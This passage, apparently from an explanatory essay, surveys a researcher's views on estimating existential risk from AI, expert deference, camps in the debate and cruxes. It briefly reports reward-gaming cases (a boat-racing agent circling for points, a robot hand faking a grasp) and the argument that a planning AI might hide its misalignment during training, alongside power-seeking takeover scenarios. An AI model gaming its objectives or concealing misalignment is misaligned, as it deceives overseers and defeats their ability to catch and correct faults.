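3. Ask whether more analysis is worth its cost. If the whole range falls between two thresholds, the decision is already clear and the work can stop.
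4. Otherwise, divide the question into smaller ones, as Carlsmith did. Machine learning experts can then answer the questions about machine learning, and economists those about economics.
5. Repeat this for each smaller question until further work would no longer be worthwhile.

In the second step, Englander leans towards giving a distribution over p(doom) instead of one number, though he is unsure how this compares with the alternatives. He also wants to weight sources in a principled way, for instance by their track records. That is difficult because nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes.

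The first step is the most useful part of the overview, since it shows how much precision a decision needs. A government that would act at any risk above 0.1% doesn't need to settle which of the model's figures, 0.37% or 9.15%, is right, but a government with a threshold of 1% does, because only the higher figure exceeds it. The overview doesn't explain how to set the threshold, which Englander calls a much more difficult question, and he was still working through the literature on it.

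### Is this a model at all?

Around the same time, the economist Tyler Cowen was complaining that people who warned about AI had never produced a proper model. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* quotes him saying on the podcast EconTalk that after some 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done." A reader of the August post brought up a prediction market on whether Cowen would accept that such a model existed by October 2023.

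The person who replied, apparently one of the authors, said that MTAIR plausibly qualified. It works through a causal process in which each step depends on the one before. Technical models could supply some of the inputs, but others, such as whether a misaligned system could cause a disaster, need expert judgment. The person added that nobody calculates the chance of a war over Taiwan from equations, and that analysts use war games and ask specialists.

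Another commenter thought that this missed Cowen's point. An economist would want to see the incentives of AI companies, regulators, hackers and the AI systems themselves, and what happens when they respond to one another. In the 2023 model, the user enters the claim that misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe, while Cowen presumably wanted a model that derives it. The commenter seems to be right, because the post's mathematical model covers only how beliefs about the steps combine, not the steps themselves.

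### What a model can add when the inputs are guesses

Martin and colleagues' best evidence that such models help comes from a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and the state had been deadlocked for decades. Using a model, they shifted the discussion to specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan. But those groups were choosing between known options for existing structures, whereas people disagree about what AI systems will be like and whether the problem exists.

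A forecasting tournament is a less encouraging precedent. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, discussed AI risk at length with specialists. The two groups came to agree on many predictions about AI but still disagreed about the risk. Martin and colleagues take this as a sign of a general distrust of such arguments. If they are right, dividing the argument into six steps may not reveal the source of the disagreement, because the sceptics object to the type of argument. The weight on the outside view would then be the most important number in the model, and one of the hardest to justify.

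The list of steps may also be incomplete. At a workshop on the model, research fellows pointed out that it covers only systems that seek power, although rapid technological or social change could lead to catastrophe without one. This omission makes the estimate too low as a measure of all existential risk from AI. The fellows also noted that some safe AI systems might already be in use when an unsafe one appears, and could help contain it. Overlooking this possibility could make the estimate too high.

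A more basic objection is that probability is the wrong tool. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that probability suits randomness, whereas uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance. He suggests reporting how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe, how strongly it counts against one, and how much is unknown. An expert who says 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, split 25 to 75, or almost no evidence, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown. The distributions in the 2023 model would show some of this difference, but the user loses it by taking the mean to make a decision.

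There are still few AI risk models that combine a detailed account of how harm could happen with an estimate of its likelihood. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes the field as in its infancy. Most published estimates measure what AI systems can do, which is only one input to a risk, and they often ignore how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. The 2023 model was early in combining a scenario with an estimate, but its scenario has only six steps and it shares their weakness in handling this dependence.

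Lohn's approach is most relevant to Englander's question about what to do when the risk cannot be quantified, but it doesn't answer it. If 99.6% is unknown, the evidence is compatible with almost any threshold, and a government still has to choose. Englander does not appear to have published a method for choosing in that case.

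## What does Englander think about AI risk and the debate over it?

Englander gave the fullest statement of his own view in *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, posted on June 27, 2022. He begins by admitting that he doesn't know how plausible the risk is. He thought there was at least a decent chance that, within 10 to 40 years, AI would reach human level or better at tasks such as long-term planning, scientific research and manipulating people. If that happened, he saw at least a non-negligible chance of permanent catastrophe, perhaps extinction or a horrible dystopia. If he had to give numbers, he would put the first chance between 5% and 95%, and the second between 0.1% and 95%.

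The chance that both happen is the product of the two, so it runs from 0.005%, or one in 20,000, to about 90%. Ranges this wide rule out only near certainty in either direction. They also give no best estimate, because they don't show which values inside them are more likely. For the second question, the midpoint is about 48% if we take the ordinary average of the two ends, but about 3% if we take their geometric mean. The range covers most thresholds at which a government might act, so under the method Englander described a year later, more analysis would be needed.

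He wrote this about five months before the release of ChatGPT, and he does not appear to have published updated ranges.

### Deferring to people who disagree

The ranges are wide largely because of epistemic modesty, which means giving weight to what informed people believe even when one's own reading of the arguments differs. Englander gives two reasons for it. Many people at least as smart as he is have thought about AI for longer and still disagree with him, so he sees little reason to assume that he is the one who is right. His own opinion also keeps changing with whatever he is reading.

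He reasoned the same way about an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder known for extreme pessimism about AI. In a comment, Englander wrote that so many smart and careful people were very unlikely to be making the crude mistakes Yudkowsky accused them of. He thought it more likely that Yudkowsky was misrepresenting them, which would be a reason to trust the rest of the essay less. Englander called this argument half-formed. Its weakness is that it would count just as much against a critic who was right.

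He applies the principle to sceptics too. In another comment, Englander wrote that if the experts turn out to know less than we thought, we should put less trust in their forecasts but also in our own, especially when ours rely on an argument such as deep learning lacking some necessary ingredient.

Englander found that the hard part of deferring to experts was deciding which ones to defer to. AI safety researchers know the arguments, but they chose the field because they were worried, and working in it may have biased them. The wider group of AI researchers is less self-selected, but many of them had clearly not considered the arguments they were attacking. He considered counting only people who had thought about the objections to their own position, going back to his own judgment, and splitting the question into smaller ones, but didn't settle on any of these. In his April 2022 slides,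 he describes surveys of experts as "kind of all over the place" and questions whether they reach the relevant people at all.

Most of the things he said would change his estimate are more about people than about AI. The best evidence would be the opinion of someone with clear expertise who had carefully considered the other side, especially if that person disagreed with close colleagues. Another MIRI researcher agreeing with Yudkowsky would hardly change his estimate. He would also listen to reasons for trusting one group over another on a particular question, and to evidence that he had misread an expert or misunderstood what a dispute was about. The last of these was the reason for many of the times he had changed his mind.

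A direct argument about AI, by contrast, would have to come with an explanation of why the experts on the other side hadn't properly considered it. If it didn't, he suggested posting it on LessWrong to see how people responded. This is an odd test by his own standards, since LessWrong attracts many of the self-selected worriers whose judgment he was unsure about.

Englander gives particular weight to what sceptics concede. His slides list points on which almost all informed experts seem to agree. For example, AGI will probably arrive eventually, though some say it could take hundreds of years. It could be misaligned and seek power, it wouldn't need to be conscious to be dangerous, and at least some people should be working on the problem. In the June post he says that such concessions are a large part of why the upper ends of his ranges are so high. But as he notes in the slides, someone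 can concede that a catastrophe is possible and still think it extremely unlikely. The concessions are therefore good evidence that the risk isn't zero, but much weaker evidence that it is anywhere near 95%.

One commenter thought the experts should try "double crux" before Englander's approach. In this technique, two people look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. In the commenter's view, recent exchanges between Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson had not identified their cruxes, and the participants often failed to describe each other's positions fairly. The commenter called this an "expert alignment" problem to solve before AI alignment.

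Englander replied that his doctoral research also covered the case where experts fail to understand each other and people still have to make decisions. The commenter answered that getting experts to understand each other looked much easier than assigning probabilities without that understanding, so if the easier task failed, there was little hope for the harder one. That may be true, but people will have to make decisions about AI whether or not the experts agree. Superforecasters and specialists were still divided after the forecasting tournament, which also suggests that Englander was right to plan for failure.

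### What to do while the experts disagree

Englander's view of the risk had not visibly changed by May 1, 2023, when he posted *My current take on existential AI risk*. He did not know whether catastrophe was extremely likely, as Yudkowsky and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought, extremely unlikely, as Hanson and the AI researcher Yann LeCun thought, or somewhere in between, as Christiano thought. He gave no numbers this time. He also did not know whether the benefits of slowing AI development, temporarily or permanently, would outweigh the drawbacks.

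His view of expertise had changed a little. In 2022 he had considered discounting experts who dismissed arguments without examining them. Now he stressed that people with deep background knowledge often have good intuitions about which ideas are worth their time. An outsider can't easily tell whether an expert is dismissing an idea out of good intuition or bias, and often both are involved. He also doubted that anyone was an expert on every important part of the question, which draws on fields from hardware engineering to evolutionary biology and political theory.

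Englander was more definite about policy in the post. He wanted proposals that look good from several perspectives, such as Hanson's "foom liability", which would increase the damages that developers owe when harm from their AI resembles the start of a runaway takeover. Hanson himself thinks such a takeover is very unlikely, but sceptics like him can accept the rule because it should cost little if they are right.

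Englander also wanted much more money and prestige to go to work that clarifies the debate. He suggested paying writers and research assistants to help experts set out their views in full, and creating journals, university posts and prizes to reward people who made the arguments on any side more rigorous. He noted that he had a conflict of interest, since some of the money would go to researchers like him. He also favoured better international coordination on technology policy and careful efforts to make the public and policy makers more aware of the risks.

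Finally, he wanted more direct work on solutions, including well-paid and prestigious jobs for researchers who would leave AI capabilities work for safety work. Geoffrey Hinton could afford to leave Google over his concerns, but many less senior researchers could not. However, Englander wanted funders to consult experts on all sides and choose work that "pretty much all the experts would agree seems worth it", because safety funding can backfire. Little work may pass this test, since any large programme will probably have a serious opponent if the experts disagree as deeply as he says.

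### Doomers, worriers and dismissers

On June 30, 2023, Englander posted *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, which divides experts into doomers, worriers and dismissers. He called the post very oversimplified.

Doomers think that AI will almost certainly destroy us, and often put the probability above 95% or even 99%. Englander named Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, who leads the AI safety company Conjecture, as prominent doomers. He traced their view to a belief that intelligence has a "secret sauce" that humans have and chimpanzees lack. An AI that acquires it, possibly by accident, would almost immediately surpass us, because it would run at digital speed and could copy itself. Current alignment methods would then fail, because researchers developed them on systems without the secret sauce. On this view, the only safe course is to stop the relevant research until someone solves alignment.

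Worriers take the danger seriously for different reasons, including AI takeover, misuse, damage to democracy and a gradual loss of control over the economy. Their estimates of the risk range from below 0.1% to above 90%. Englander guessed that most people working on AGI safety or policy are worriers, and his own 2022 ranges would make him one too. Worriers often give contradictory advice. Some want to continue AGI research because they think it is the only way to develop the tools for alignment, while others call that reckless. When a commenter doubted that anyone wanted to continue for that reason, others suggested OpenAI's Sam Altman and people at the top AI companies, especially Anthropic.

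Dismissers say existential risk from AI should play no part in policy. Some are confident that dangerous AI is very far away, that it will arrive gradually enough for society to adapt, or that alignment will be easy. Others dislike every proposed solution more than the problem, and Englander thought many dismissers belonged to this group. A few don't think it would be so bad if AI replaced humanity.

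The camps therefore differ in more than p(doom). A worrier at 90% is closer to a doomer than to most other worriers. A dismisser who objects to government intervention on principle might think the risk considerable, and better estimates of it would do little to persuade them.

A commenter objected to Englander's account of doomers, saying that Leahy is worried because he thinks no secret sauce remains to be found. The commenter thought that after GPT-4, more data and computing power might be enough to reach AGI, and expected doom by default. Englander answered "Fair" and accepted that people usually become doomers through either the secret sauce theory or extremely short timelines. In a note added to the post, he also mentioned people who think humanity would fail to solve alignment even with more time.

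The secret sauce theory doesn't necessarily lead to doom either. Another comment pointed out that some optimists believe in it and think the secret sauce would make an AI humanlike enough to behave morally. Doomers are presumably worried by the further claim that an AI could be extremely capable and still not care about us, which someone can believe with or without the secret sauce theory.

### Presenting the risk to engineers

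In *On presenting the case for AI risk*, posted on March 8, 2022, Englander wrote that he hardly ever met resistance when he talked about AI risk, so he was puzzled that others had such trouble getting people to care. He mostly spoke to engineers, and he started with faults in the systems they already had.

The April slides include several examples of such faults. An AI agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to collect points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. A robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. A few blank labels on a stop sign made an image classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In each case the designers noticed the problem only afterwards.

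The same faults should be more dangerous in more powerful systems, possibly catastrophic. Englander says his listeners often reached this conclusion before he stated it. He would then offer them reasons not to worry, such as that nobody would be stupid enough to deploy a powerful system without safeguards, and they would reject these. One typical answer was that they had seen that movie and it didn't end well.

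He met resistance mainly when he began with the long-term future, or when the listener already associated the subject with utilitarianism or science fiction. In a later comment, though, he said that people who thought of *The Terminator* could usually separate the time travel and humanoid robots from the real concern. His April slides don't strictly follow his own advice, since they mention human extinction before present systems, but he probably made them for an audience that had come to hear about existential risk. Two weeks earlier, he had asked forum users what to include in a guest lecture on that topic.

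Englander called all this anecdotal. His listeners worked on military, space and public health systems, where nobody will deploy a product that isn't extremely reliable, so they already had a professional reason to care about safety. He was also mostly asking them to do more about the safety of current AI, which is easier to accept than a claim about extinction. He thought machine learning researchers at a commercial startup might be much harder to convince.

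The most important objection in the comments was that people may agree with the argument without acting on it. One reader had also found that people readily accepted this version of it, but none had changed what they did unless they were already involved in effective altruism. Another worried that an organisation might set up a team on algorithmic bias, feel that it had dealt with safety, and take more risks elsewhere.

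Englander replied that he had seen people become more interested in joining or promoting safety projects, and that the greater benefit was a culture of safety. He gave no examples, and people can become more interested without changing jobs. In a separate short post, he reported that engineers usually agreed and then said that other issues mattered too, or that they had a regular job. He believed many would gladly work on AGI safety if someone paid them enough and removed the other barriers. He partly concedes the objection here, because this means persuasion alone won't get them to switch. It also explains why he later wanted well-paid jobs for people who switch.

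Another reader, playing devil's advocate, said we should expect faults like these from a young technology and asked why engineers wouldn't fix them long before they killed everyone. Englander answered that he raised such points himself, that listeners often rebutted them, and that by then he had enough credibility to argue the rest. His reply explains how he persuades people but doesn't answer the question. The slides come closer to answering it. An AI that can plan and understands human psychology would have a reason to hide its misalignment during training, so engineers might not see the fault in time to fix it.

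### Does work on present systems help?

The same doubt applies to near-term safety research, which is much of what Englander's laboratory could offer. In his slides, he leaves open whether methods for today's systems will work on far more capable ones. He also lists two ways the work could do harm. It could make AI more valuable and so intensify the race to build it, or make people complacent.

Englander had been weighing these arguments since at least June 2021, when he leaned towards thinking that the most important benefit was indirect. He thought promoting the work would lead others in industry, government and universities to build the tools, organisations and regulations that society would need later. But he also thought that unreliability was keeping AI out of many valuable uses, including military ones, and that solving the problem would speed up development. By March 2022 he was clearly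 in favour of promoting near-term research and promised a post explaining why, but he doesn't appear to have published it.

### Cruxes and meta-cruxes

Englander returned to the structure of the disagreement in *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, an April 28, 2024 post that asked LessWrong readers for their cruxes and defined the term numerically. A claim is a crux for you if you give it between a 5% and a 95% chance of being true, and if your p(doom) would shift by at least 5% depending on the answer. Suppose you think advanced AI is equally likely to seek power or not, and you put the risk at 18% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. Your p(doom) is then 10%, and power-seeking is a crux because learning the answer would move that estimate by 8 percentage points.

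This definition of a crux works badly for people whose p(doom) is very low or very high. If a crux has to shift your p(doom) by five percentage points, one of its two answers must put your p(doom) at 5% or more, and you must give that answer at least a 5% chance. Your overall estimate then can't be lower than 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore has no single crux, and neither does someone at 99.9%. The exercise suits people who are worried but not certain of doom, although the sharpest disagreement is between people at the two extremes.

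The replies were few but detailed. One commenter was 90% confident that successful training would continue to depend on methods with frequent, informative feedback, such as predicting text, and said their p(doom) would rise sharply if this was false. Another suspected that many people give low estimates because they consider only the first few years after AGI arrives. If so, some people who seem to disagree about p(doom) are estimating the risk over different periods.

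Englander then looked for disagreements about how to reason. *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates*, from May 19, draws on several years of reading for his PhD, which he said was on pause because his grant had run out. He listed four:

- whether a chain of reasoning is enough to justify concern, or only experiments and proofs are;
- how much weight to give the details of the case compared with broad trends and similar cases;
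- how far to defer to people who know more;
- how much risk to tolerate.

The first is a change from the year before, when Englander said in the post on the three camps that he did not understand people who worry only about risks backed by rigorous scientific evidence. He now treated their position as one side of a basic disagreement and said it was most common among engineers and working scientists. That may be another reason his talks went well, since they began with faults an engineer could observe.

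He thought the third differed from the others because it isn't symmetrical. Forecasts should converge if everyone became modest and spread further apart if everyone relied on their own judgment. This is plausible, but convergence wouldn't make the forecasts more accurate. If everyone defers, there are fewer independent opinions to defer to. Englander wasn't fully convinced that people really disagree about modesty, since they often mean different things by it.

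A commenter suggested adding the question of whether it would be acceptable for more advanced beings to replace humanity. Englander agreed that this mattered to some people but doubted the view was common enough to include.

### Stating an opponent's view

People who disagree about how to reason first have to understand each other, and Englander thought that few manage to. In *Understanding rationality vs. ideology debates*, posted on May 12, 2024, he wrote that he had been trying for years to understand views very different from his own and still often found it extremely difficult. Sometimes the two sides use a word in slightly different senses, or one side makes a factual claim and the other hears a declaration of loyalty to a group.

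The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test as a way to check whether someone understands an opposing view. In the version that LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes, Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. In April 2023, Englander asked LessWrong readers for a version of LeCun's argument that would pass such a test.

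*On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)*, from July 10, 2024, appears to be Englander's last published argument about disagreement. It makes the Ideological Turing Test much harder. A participant must defend the other side through a long debate with expert questioners, without leaving out relevant information or making that side look irrational. They must also answer every argument they would use for their real position. Englander claimed that nobody can pass unless they think the other side is rational from some perspective and have no knockdown argument against it. If a participant had such an argument, the questioners could use it, and the participant would have no good reply.

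A commenter accepted the claim as stated but objected to what it seemed to imply. The commenter argued that some people hold a position only because they don't know certain facts. You would fail the test for such a position however well you understood it, because there is no good answer to give. Caplan's test measures understanding, whereas Englander's also depends on whether the other position is defensible.

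The objection is right, and it also applies to AI risk. If LeCun's argument failed Englander's test, the person presenting it might have misunderstood LeCun, or LeCun might be wrong. Someone would have to judge the argument itself to find out which, and Englander's modesty makes him reluctant to rely on his own judgment for that.
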